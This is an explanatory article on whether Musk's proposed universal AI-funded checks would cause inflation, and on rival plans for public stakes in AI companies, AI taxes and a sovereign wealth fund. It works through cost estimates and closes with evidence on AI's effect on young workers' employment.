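M is the amount of money in the economy. V is its velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar on newly produced goods and services. P is the price level, and Y is the quantity of goods and services produced. Suppose the people of a small island have $100, spend each dollar three times a year and produce nothing but 150 loaves of bread. They spend $300 a year on the bread, so a loaf costs $2.

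Now the island's government prints another $50, which raises the money supply by 50 percent. If the bakers make 10 percent more bread, $450 of spending buys 165 loaves, and the price rises about 36 percent, to $2.73. If they make 60 percent more, the same $450 buys 240 loaves, and the price falls about 6 percent, to $1.88.

So Musk's claim is coherent. He relies on the textbook rule that printing money causes inflation, but expects output (Y) to grow more than the money supply (M). Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* instead describes his view as one in which that rule "quietly breaks".

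The example assumes that V stays the same, which is sometimes close to the truth. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the US money supply grew at an annual rate of about 6.6 percent and the dollar value of output at 6.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But V can change a lot when people suddenly save more or rush to spend.

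Economists disagree about how closely to watch the money supply. Hanke and Greenwood (2025), economists at Johns Hopkins University, criticize the common view that monetary policy is about interest rates. Hanke told Fortune that the Federal Reserve "does not adhere to the quantity theory of money", the theory built on this equation. Their work partly supports Musk's reasoning about inflation, but not his forecast of how much AI will produce.

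### The cost of $1,000 and $5,000 a month

Musk has not given an amount, so any cost estimate must assume one. The United States had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, of whom 72.0 million were under 18, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026). Paying each of the remaining adults, about 270 million people, $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year. At $5,000 a month, the cost would be $16.2 trillion, more than half of annual US GDP.

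M2, the usual broad measure of money, includes cash, bank deposits and some similar savings. It was $23.5 trillion in October 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*. The table shows what would happen in the first year if the government paid for the checks entirely with new money, V stayed the same and the money supply did not otherwise grow.

| Monthly check | Cost per year | Increase in the money supply | Price rise if output grows 4.3% |
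|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3.24 trillion | 14% | 9% |
| $5,000 | $16.2 trillion | 69% | 62% |

To keep prices steady, output would have to grow as fast as the money supply, by 14 percent with the smaller check or 69 percent with the larger one. The 4.3 percent in the last column is the economy's annual growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

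The table favors Musk's case by leaving out other growth in the money supply, such as the deposits banks create when they make loans. M2 rose by $1.3 trillion, or 5.9 percent, in the year to October without any universal checks. If output grows by 4.3 percent and V does not change, the money supply can grow by only about $1 trillion before prices rise. That $1 trillion would pay each adult about $310 a month, but the money supply is already growing by more than $1 trillion without the checks.

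### How soon the output would have to arrive

Musk's case is stronger over a longer period. A check of a fixed size adds a smaller percentage to the money supply each year because the supply keeps growing. After ten years of $1,000 checks, the money supply would be about 2.4 times its present size. Output growth of 9 percent a year would be enough to leave prices where they started.

Ten years of $5,000 checks would multiply the money supply by almost eight. Musk has projected that Tesla's Optimus robots could increase output 10 to 100 times, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*. If output rose tenfold over the same ten years, prices would fall about 21 percent.

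But the timing of that growth matters a great deal. Suppose the $5,000 checks start immediately, while the economy grows at 4.3 percent a year for five years and then grows much faster. By the end of the fifth year, the money supply would be 4.4 times as large and output only 1.2 times as large, so prices would be about 3.6 times as high. A retiree with $100,000 in the bank could buy what $28,000 buys now. Prices would then collapse over the next five years, which would ruin many people who had borrowed when prices were high. Over the whole decade, output would still grow more than the money supply, as Musk predicted.

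In the Henry George School of Social Science's *What Would Henry George Say?*, the economist Ibrahima Dramé found some theoretical merit in Musk's argument but noted that it assumes supply can respond quickly to the new spending. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that AI and robots would not produce enough, relative to money or demand, to prevent inflation, Fox Business reported. He gave no figures to support this forecast, so it does not refute Musk's.

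So far, AI has added to demand but not much to supply. A company that builds a data center buys land, steel and electrical equipment now, while the extra output comes later, if at all. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes part of the recent growth to this construction. She also reports that the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October, compared with its 2 percent target.

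AI investment was one of several causes of the inflation. Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, points to energy and several other costs, and notes that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September. Checks starting in 2027 could put trillions of dollars into people's accounts while the central bank was trying to slow spending.

The checks could also reduce output if they led people to work less. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* makes this objection, though it accepts that AI will push prices down. In the OpenResearch study, people who received $1,000 a month worked about 4 percent fewer hours than the control group. If hours fell that much across the economy, output might drop by 2 or 3 percent, which would cancel most of an average year's growth. The loss would matter less as machines took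 over more of the work.

### New money, borrowed money and taxes

Checks that Congress funds with taxes don't add to the money supply. Suppose a surgeon pays an extra $12,000 in tax and a cook receives it. The surgeon puts off remodeling her kitchen, and the cook moves to a better apartment. Total spending stays about the same, although it may rise somewhat if the surgeon would have saved part of the money. Demand shifts from kitchen cabinets to apartments, so some prices may change even if the average does not.

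Many people would both receive a check and pay for it. An office manager who gets $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax has no more to spend than before, so the $3.24 trillion gross cost of a $1,000 monthly check greatly overstates how much spending power would move from one person to another. Widerquist and Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar estimated that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost only 2.67 percent of GDP. A figure that low must exclude money that people pay in tax and get straight back.

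The government could also borrow. When it sells a bond to a saver, it passes an existing dollar on to someone else, so the money supply does not grow, but the government owes the saver that dollar plus interest. If the Federal Reserve later buys the bond, it pays with money that it creates, and the result is much the same as if the government had issued new money for the checks, as in Musk's version.

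Widerquist supports a high basic income but argues that the government could not rely on Musk's forecast about prices to fund it year after year. He expects that people who gained from the checks would at some point spend enough to push prices up, and that the government would have to discourage spending by wealthier people. He considers well-targeted taxes the best tool for this.

On that view, taxes not only raise revenue but also free up workers and other resources to produce what the recipients buy. A bricklayer building a swimming pool cannot also build an apartment block, however much money the government creates. If a tax leads the pool's owner to cancel it, the bricklayer can work on the apartments instead. Robots that can lay bricks would reduce the need for such a tax, so its size could depend on how much the machines were actually producing.

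### Why housing and energy could get more expensive

The equation gives one price level for the whole economy, but people pay thousands of different prices. In The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*, the economist Peter C. Earle argues that this makes Musk's ratio of money to output misleading. He writes that AI may sharply reduce the cost of digital services and standardized manufactured goods, but it will not make land in Manhattan more abundant.

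The OpenResearch payments went to too few people to affect rents, but checks for everyone could. Builders can put up more apartments, and robots might lower construction costs, but builders would still need land, permits, and connections to water and power. Until the new buildings were ready, part of each tenant's check would go to a landlord as higher rent. In *Elon Musk Lays Out 'the Best Way To Deal With Unemployment'* (Davis, 2026), Adelphi University professor Mariano Torres similarly argues that new income raises prices for housing and health care because the supply of both is limited and concentrated in few hands.

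Energy is also a bottleneck because AI itself uses a lot of it. Data centers compete with households for electricity, and power plants and transmission lines take years to build. US electricity prices rose 0.9 percent in October 2026, faster than energy prices overall, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026). An important price can therefore climb quickly during an AI boom, although one month of data cannot show how much of the increase came from AI.

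These differences matter most to people with little money. Suppose housing and energy become 30 percent more expensive while everything else becomes 20 percent cheaper. A family that spends $4,000 a month, including $1,600 on housing and energy, pays $480 more for those and $480 less for the rest, so its cost of living stays the same. A poorer family that spends $2,000, including $1,200 on housing and energy, pays $360 more for those and only $160 less for the rest. Its costs rise by 10 percent, and it would need a larger check even if official inflation were zero.

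Musk's supporters could reply that land is scarce mainly near good jobs. If work became optional, people could move to places with cheap land, and rents in expensive cities might fall. That is plausible in the long run, but in the early years many people would still have jobs in those cities, and others would want to stay near their families.

### What happened after the pandemic payments

The United States came closest to universal checks during the pandemic, when Congress sent most adults three payments in 2020 and 2021, of $1,200, $600 and $1,400. The payments cost roughly $800 billion in total. Inflation then reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. Davis treats this as a warning about Musk's plan, and adds that US home prices rose 38 percent between the second quarters of 2020 and 2022, from $317,100 to $437,700.

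The timing alone does not show that the checks caused prices to rise. Mortgage rates were unusually low for much of that period, and people who could now work from home wanted more space. Factories and ports could not keep up with orders, and energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine.

In 2022, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that government support had added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. They compared the United States with other rich countries, which had suffered many of the same shortages but had mostly done less to raise household incomes. The estimate covers unemployment benefits and other aid as well as the checks.

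Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, put more weight on supply. They concluded in 2023 that most of the early surge came from energy and food prices and from shortages of particular goods, such as cars. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a shortage can occur when factories make fewer cars or when people with extra money order more of them, and the two causes are hard to tell apart in the data.

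Assuming that the velocity of money (V) stays constant can be misleading, as it would have been during the pandemic. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2021, the money supply grew by about 40 percent while output grew by only a few percent. With a constant V, prices would have risen by roughly 35 percent. Consumer prices actually rose by 8 or 9 percent over those two years, and by about 6 percent more in 2022. V fell because many households saved their payments or used them to pay off debt.

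By that standard, the estimate that $1,000 monthly checks would raise prices 9 percent in the first year may be too high. But people are more likely to save a one-time payment than a monthly one they expect to receive for life. The monthly checks would also exceed the full $3,200 from the pandemic in the fourth month, and would then continue.

Musk can reasonably reply to this comparison that the pandemic restricted production, whereas he predicts an enormous increase in it. If robots had kept producing cars and building materials throughout 2021, the same payments would have caused less inflation. The pandemic is therefore a better guide to the effects of checks sent before robots raise production than of checks sent afterward.

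### The danger of falling prices

The best argument for Musk's position is that doing nothing could also be harmful. In the spring, according to the Miami Herald, he wrote that if machines increase output, "you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation". Disinflation means that prices rise more slowly, but he seems to have meant deflation, when prices fall. Fortune (2026) reported that by July he was predicting that deflation would be the main economic problem of the coming era.

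The equation supports him on this. If output rose 60 percent while the money supply and V stayed the same, prices would fall by more than a third. Falling prices are harmless when limited to some products, such as televisions, which have been getting cheaper for decades, but they cause trouble when they spread across the economy, because debts stay the same. Suppose a couple earns $6,000 a month and pays $2,000 on a mortgage. If prices fall by 20 percent and their employers cut pay to match, they earn $4,800 but still owe $2,000, so the mortgage rises from 33 to 42 percent of their income.

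Deflation would also make the federal debt harder to bear (Fortune, 2026). If prices fell by a fifth, a debt of $38 trillion would be as heavy as $47.5 trillion is today. This complicates Musk's prediction that AI will both solve the debt problem and cause deflation. Very fast growth could still make the debt manageable, since the government would collect taxes from a much larger economy.

Automation could make deflation worse by increasing output while taking away customers' wages. The Swedish article *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (Colliander, 2026) describes the result as falling demand followed by layoffs and bankruptcies. The central bank would normally respond by cutting interest rates so that people borrow and spend more. But it cannot cut rates far below zero, and someone who has lost her job may not be able to get a loan at any rate. A check would reach her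 directly. In that situation, Musk's proposal would be a sensible way to keep the economy running, and creating new money would be less likely to cause inflation than it is now.

Musk's promise of no inflation still depends on someone keeping the checks small enough. Fortune quotes him as arguing that the government "simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output grows. But he told The Economist that the government could create the money in a database, which would also let it create too much.

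The Federal Reserve could limit money creation to what its 2 percent inflation target allows. If output grew 20 percent in a year and the velocity of money did not change, the money supply could grow by 22.4 percent, or about $5.3 trillion. If all of that went into checks, each adult could receive about $1,600 a month. But if output grew by only 3 percent the next year, the same rule would allow about $450 a month. Someone who had signed a lease expecting the larger checks to continue might not be able to pay the rent unless the government used taxes to make up the difference.

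## Cash or shares, who pays and what each person would get

Musk would send everyone cash, while Altman would rather give people shares or computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic would each combine investments with cash benefits.

| Proposal | What people would receive | Who would receive it | Source of the money | Start | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's universal high income | Federal checks large enough for a comfortable life | Everyone | New money, judging by his July remarks | No date or trigger | Amount, frequency, citizenship rules |
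| OpenAI's April paper | Returns from a Public Wealth Fund, plus temporary cash, training and wage insurance | Every citizen (fund); displaced workers (benefits) | AI companies and government (fund); higher taxes on capital | At a set level of disruption (benefits); no date for the fund | Size of the fund, tax rates, threshold |
| Altman's shared ownership | Company shares or computing power | Everyone | AI companies | No date | Amount, and the choice between shares and computing power |
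| Amodei's and Anthropic's graduated support | Capital accounts and wage insurance, then longer unemployment benefits, then long-term income support | Young adults and exposed workers, then the unemployed, then much of the workforce | Taxes, possibly on AI companies, capital gains, consumption or AI use | Now, with more at about 10 percent unemployment and above historical peaks | Tax rates, size of payments, which peak |

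None of the four specifies how much a person would receive. Over the summer, though, the Trump administration and members of Congress took up related ideas with percentages, valuations and tax rates that can be used to estimate what people might get.

### Cash compared with shares

A tenant can pay her rent with a check on the day it arrives, but to pay with shares she needs an account and a buyer, and she may have to sell when the price is low. If the check is the same every month, she can also sign a lease without guessing what she will receive in later months. Quartz called universal basic compute "a kind of universal basic income with extra steps", and that description also fits shares for someone who needs rent money.

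As Altman argued, a fixed check falls behind when the economy grows. A check of $1,000 a month now equals about 13 percent of US output per person. If output per person grew by 10 percent a year for a decade, the same check would equal about 5 percent. With steady prices, the recipient could buy as much as before, but richer neighbors could outbid her for scarce things, such as a home near her family. Shares in successful AI companies would rise in value as the economy grew.

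Shares are also harder to take away. Congress can cut a benefit in the next budget, but confiscating stock that people already own would be a much bigger step. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump prefers equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Vance also argued that it would be hard to spread the trillions of dollars that AI companies may create over the next 10 to 20 years through taxes alone, Digital Today reported.

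People get these advantages only if they keep their shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few people ended up owning much of Russian industry. A national fund avoids this problem because citizens cannot sell their part of it, but they get only what the fund pays out.

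That income can fall quickly. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. If a fund that paid each person $1,000 a year lost as much and kept paying out the same percentage of its value, the payment would drop to $750. The cut could come during a recession, when more people would depend on the money.

A technology can also succeed while its early shareholders lose money. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares the AI boom with earlier booms in canals, railways and internet companies, when investors put in too much money and prices later fell. It also notes that a handful of large technology companies make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Many people with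 retirement savings therefore already own a good deal of AI-related stock. People with no savings would gain the most from a public stake but are also the least able to get through a bad year.

For them, shares make more sense on top of a cash payment than in place of one. Cash would cover rent and food, and the shares would give them part of the growth. Anthropic's framework comes closest to this, since it would open investment accounts now and pay cash to people who lose their jobs.

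### OpenAI's offer of 5 percent

On June 5, Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that the American public could become partners in the AI revolution. "It would make 'em rich," he said (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). The government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026).

Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025 and discussed it again with officials in the week of Trump's remarks, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Under the proposal, OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund and other AI companies would give up similar stakes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington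 a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026).

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so 5 percent of it would be worth $42.6 billion. Divided among 341.8 million US residents, that would be a one-time payment of about $125 each. If the fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value every year, each person would get about $6 a year.

The table applies the same arithmetic to larger stakes. One is a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, an example from Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Another is half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic had reached by the summer. The largest is the fund Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June.

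| Public stake | Total value | Value per US resident | Yearly payment at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 2% of a $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $176 | $9 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $909 billion | $2,660 | $133 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would not provide everyone with an income, even if the company grew extraordinarily. For the stake to pay everyone $1,000 a month, OpenAI would have to be worth about $1,640 trillion, roughly 14 times the world's yearly economic output. The offer is better understood as a small bonus, or as the first of many contributions that a fund would need.

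Senior officials disagreed about where any shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in children's Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, according to *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* (Mueller, 2026). If OpenAI's 5 percent went only to the 72 million residents under 18, each would get about $590, and adults who lost their jobs to AI would get nothing. At a return of 5 percent a year, a newborn's share would grow to about $1,420 by age 18.

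Bessent's option also faced a legal obstacle. The accounts could hold only index funds, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025), so either Congress would have to change that rule or the government would have to sell the OpenAI shares and put the proceeds into index funds. Selling would spread the risk, but the children would no longer have a special stake in OpenAI.

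OpenAI's existing owners, including the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, would bear the cost of the gift. The foundation holds 26 percent of the company. If OpenAI issued new shares to the government, that stake would shrink to 24.7 percent, and the foundation would have about $11 billion less for its charitable work.

Fortune suggested that giving up a small stake before OpenAI goes public would cost relatively little and earn political goodwill. It may earn goodwill, but the cost would rise with OpenAI's share price. If the price tripled after the gift, the owners would have given away three times as much. Giving the stake early is cheaper mainly if OpenAI keeps issuing shares afterward. If it increased the number of shares by 10 percent, the public's stake would fall from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent, unless the agreement prevented it.

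Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. Axios also described a more encouraging precedent, the 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel that the government took in August 2025. By early July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent. But the public can get money from the stake only if the government sells shares or Intel pays dividends, and Intel suspended its dividend in 2024.

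The Intel deal relied on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip manufacturing. No similar law covers AI developers, so Axios expected a deal with them to need an act of Congress. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* described the talks as still "conceptual". The negotiators would also have to settle whether the government's shares carried votes, which could complicate the foundation's control of OpenAI.

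Anthropic's position is less clear than some headlines suggested. Tech Times wrote that the company "wants no part of it", but its source, a person familiar with the matter, said that Anthropic was not in talks about providing equity. That does not mean the company opposes the idea. Fortune reported that Trump's announcement had caught Anthropic off guard, and five days later the company published its framework, which includes accounts that could hold AI shares. Anthropic supports a public stake in principle but has not publicly offered the government any of its own equity.

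As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of an agreement between OpenAI and the administration. The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's August briefing. Trump's remarks had not led to a published plan, and it was unclear whether Google, Meta or Anthropic would join one.

### Sanders's bill for 50 percent

Sanders proposed to take ten times as large a stake, whether or not the companies agreed. Soon after Sanders announced the idea, Altman approached him privately, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Altman agreed the public should have a stake in AI companies. But Sanders also wanted the public to be able to stop harmful AI developments, which a small stake would not allow.

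He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Companies would pay the tax only in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Someone who had owned 2 percent of the company would then own 1 percent.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* also covers shares that a company issues later, including those it gives employees. For every new share, the company would have to give another to the fund, which would make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. If a company worth $100 billion raised $10 billion this way, the fund's stake would grow from $50 billion to $55 billion without the fund paying anything, and the existing private owners would lose $5 billion. AI developers that spend more than they earn would have a strong reason to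 borrow instead, which is riskier for a company without steady profits.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, estimates that a 5 percent yearly dividend could provide more than $1,000 per person. Paying every resident exactly $1,000 would cost $342 billion. At a 5 percent payout, that would require a fund of about $6.8 trillion and companies worth about twice as much, $13.7 trillion.

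OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are worth far less than that. The bill's tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from large AI models, AI data centers, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots, although Osmonbekov describes it as a tax on those three companies. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the think tank American Action Forum, objects that the tax would probably reach well beyond the leading AI developers. Sanders's $1,000 depends on taxing those other companies, since half of OpenAI and Anthropic would pay each person only about $133 a year.

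Many of the other companies also have businesses unrelated to AI. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, they would have 90 days to separate those businesses, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. An advertising company that runs its ads and its AI services with the same engineers, data centers and models could not easily divide itself in that time. The split would also determine how much the fund received, so owners would want to put as much value as possible in the part the tax did not cover.

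The $7 trillion estimate uses valuations from before the tax. Investors might pay less for companies that had to share future stock sales with the government and accept its representatives on their boards. If the companies' value fell by 20 percent, the yearly payment would drop to about $820. Altman allowed for a 15 percent fall in his 2021 plan, which had a much lower tax rate.

Finding the cash would be an even bigger problem. Under the bill, payouts could not require the fund to sell its shares. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). To give the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because private shareholders would receive the other half. That exceeds the nearly $600 billion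 the Congressional Research Service expected companies to invest in AI in the United States in 2026. If dividends equaled 1 percent of the companies' value, each person would get about $205.

Even that would not be guaranteed, because Congress would have to approve the spending and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of checks. Alaska's legislators have cut their state's dividend in a similar way.

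The public's payments would shrink if AI companies lost value. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses, and the Treasury would not lose money it had invested, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the bill would set each payout using the average of the fund's month-end values over a single year. If a crash cut the fund's value by a quarter and the fund did not recover, most or all of the reduction would reach people within a year or two.

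The cost would fall mainly, but not only, on richer people, who own most stocks. A retiree with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has more than $40,000 in the large technology companies that the Congressional Research Service lists. If the tax applied to those companies' entire value, she could lose about $20,000 in exchange for perhaps $1,000 a year. Her actual loss would be smaller, since the companies could keep their other businesses. Someone with no investments would lose nothing and receive the same payment.

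The bill's findings also overstate the industry's support for a fund. They list Musk as a supporter and quote his April post, which proposed federal checks and did not mention a fund. They attribute a sovereign wealth fund proposal to Anthropic. The bill's summary links that claim to Anthropic's earlier list of policy ideas, which the company said were not necessarily its own positions.

The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill under the Constitution if it passed. It did not name the grounds, but two seem likely. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and shareholders could argue that a demand for half of a company is a taking rather than a tax. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable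 here because AI companies are concentrated in a few states. Sanders calls his levy an excise tax on AI activity, which would exempt it from that rule, but a court could disagree. OpenAI's donation would avoid both problems because it would be voluntary.

Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December and will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. After the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections, the next Congress might consider it more favorably, but Trump could still veto it.

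### Taxing AI companies instead

The government could collect part of AI companies' profits through taxes, without owning shares. Axios quoted the AI governance advisor Kevin Bankston, who wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." on X.

A tax on profits works much like a share without a vote. When an AI company makes $100 in profit, it owes $21 in federal corporate tax and has $79 left. A 5 percent stake entitles the public to $3.95 of the $79, provided the company pays it out. Raising the tax rate from 21 to about 25 percent would collect the same amount. The rate would have to be about 60 percent to match Sanders's 50 percent stake.

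Shares are worth something before a company earns any profit, so the government could sell them to pay people early. Sanders would give up most of that advantage by making the fund depend on dividends. But a tax is easier for Congress to raise or lower later, and it would not make the government a part-owner of companies it regulates.

Congress could also tax AI sales instead of profits. At 3 percent, the rate of the token tax Amodei floated in 2025, every $100 billion of AI revenue would yield $3 billion, or about $11 per adult. Paying each resident $1,000 a year would require $11.4 trillion in AI revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in tens of billions of dollars (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*), so the tax would raise at most a few billion from them.

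Three House Democrats, Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee, have turned the idea into a bill that would tax major AI companies, Osmonbekov reported on September 1. Each company would owe 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever was higher. These rates would apply when unemployment was 5 percent or less and would rise with unemployment above that level. Anthropic's framework would also expand the policy response as the damage grew, but in this bill unemployment would determine the tax rates themselves.

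Having two formulas could make the tax harder to avoid. For example, a company might sell $10 billion of AI services but also use its models heavily in its own free products. If all its tokens were worth $30 billion, it would owe $600 million under the token formula and only $300 million under the revenue formula. But nobody pays for the tokens in a free product, so officials would have to estimate their value. With the price of AI falling quickly, last year's estimate could be far too high.

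The revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, rather than checks. That makes a big difference when the amounts are small. Split among all adults, $3 billion is $11 each. Split among the roughly 7 million people unemployed in the spring, it is about $430 each. It could instead pay 50,000 people $60,000 each for a year's work, which would be enough to matter to them, though none of these uses would offset mass unemployment.

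The House bill's revenue would grow fastest when unemployment and AI sales rose together. If unemployment rose during an AI market crash, Congress would raise taxes on companies whose sales might be falling, and could have less money for jobs when more people needed them.

Other Democrats proposed different taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax based partly on the energy data centers use, and Senator Ron Wyden proposed a new excise tax and changes to how the government taxes data centers. Energy is easier to measure than the value of a token, but a tax on it would fall hardest on companies with inefficient data centers, not on those whose products replaced the most workers.

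Some technology executives support taxing AI use. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its token use. At that rate, $100 billion of AI sales would yield about $37 per adult. OpenAI and Anthropic did not tell Fortune whether they supported the proposed taxes. Neither Sanders's bill nor the House bill had become law by early December, and both would need to be reintroduced in January.

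### What economists would tax

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argues that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", Osmonbekov reported. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo provided good evidence for this in 2020, when they estimated that US taxes took more than 25 percent of the income from labor but only about 5 percent of the income from equipment and software. A company could therefore save money by automating a job even when the machine was no better at it than the worker. The economists preferred to tax labor less and capital more, with a special tax on automation as a fallback.

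A tax on AI use is a blunt way to correct this imbalance, since it applies whether or not anyone loses a job. It could also apply several times to one product. If a developer sold $100 of AI to a software company, which used it in an AI service sold for $200, a 3 percent tax on both sales would collect $9. If the two companies merged, they would owe only $6. Economists generally prefer not to tax what businesses buy from one another, because such taxes change how companies produce things.

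There may still be a case for a temporary tax on robots. In 2022, Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modeled an economy where older workers in routine jobs cannot switch to other kinds of work. They found that the government should tax robots until those workers retire and then drop the tax, because younger people can choose other careers from the start. That conclusion would not hold if, as Amodei fears, AI could also do the jobs younger people would choose instead.

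In that more extreme case, Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to consumption taxes. People who live on profits pay these taxes when they spend, and the taxes don't discourage investment the way a tax on capital does.

Consumption is also a far larger tax base than AI sales are today. Americans spend more than $20 trillion a year on goods and services. A 10 percent tax on half of that would raise about $1 trillion, enough to pay each adult roughly $3,700 a year. Everyone would pay the tax when they bought things, including people who had lost their jobs, but most poor people would receive more than they paid. Someone who spent $15,000 on taxed items would pay $1,500 and receive $3,700, while someone who spent $100,000 would pay $10,000 and receive the same amount.

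If AI systems produced most goods and also used a growing share of them, for example to build more data centers and robots, people's spending would become a small part of the economy and consumption taxes would no longer be enough. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems themselves. They compare choosing the rate to harvesting a natural resource, because a government that takes too much this year leaves less to grow for later.

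Suppose the machines are worth $100 and grow by 20 percent a year. If the government takes all of the growth, it gets $20 every year. If it takes half, it gets $10 in the first year, but the machines still grow by 10 percent a year, so from the ninth year on it collects more than $20 a year. The right rate depends on how much people value income now compared with income later. A child with an investment account can wait nine years for a larger payment, but someone who has just lost her wage needs money now.

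## How much work AI has replaced, and when payments should begin

The number of Americans who have lost a job to AI is hard to measure, but so far it is too small to stand out in the unemployment rate. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.3 percent in the spring, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, but employers cut 6,000. These monthly estimates are rough, and in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), only a change of at least about 122,000 jobs counts as statistically significant.

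Unemployment fell partly because fewer people were working or looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. If that million had stayed in the labor force and found no work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6 percent. Low immigration is probably one reason the labor force shrank. The economist Dean Baker considers the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month enough to keep unemployment from rising with net immigration near zero, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

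In October, 4.8 million people worked part-time because they could not get full-time hours, and 1.6 million wanted a job and had looked for one in the past year but not in the past month. Adding them to the 7.1 million unemployed raises the unemployment rate to about 7.9 percent. These figures don't show how many of these people AI affected.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is replacing workers concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or assist with. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed.

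From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

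The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI rather than use it for help. The researchers based that distinction on Anthropic's data on Claude, so it reflects the habits of one company's users.

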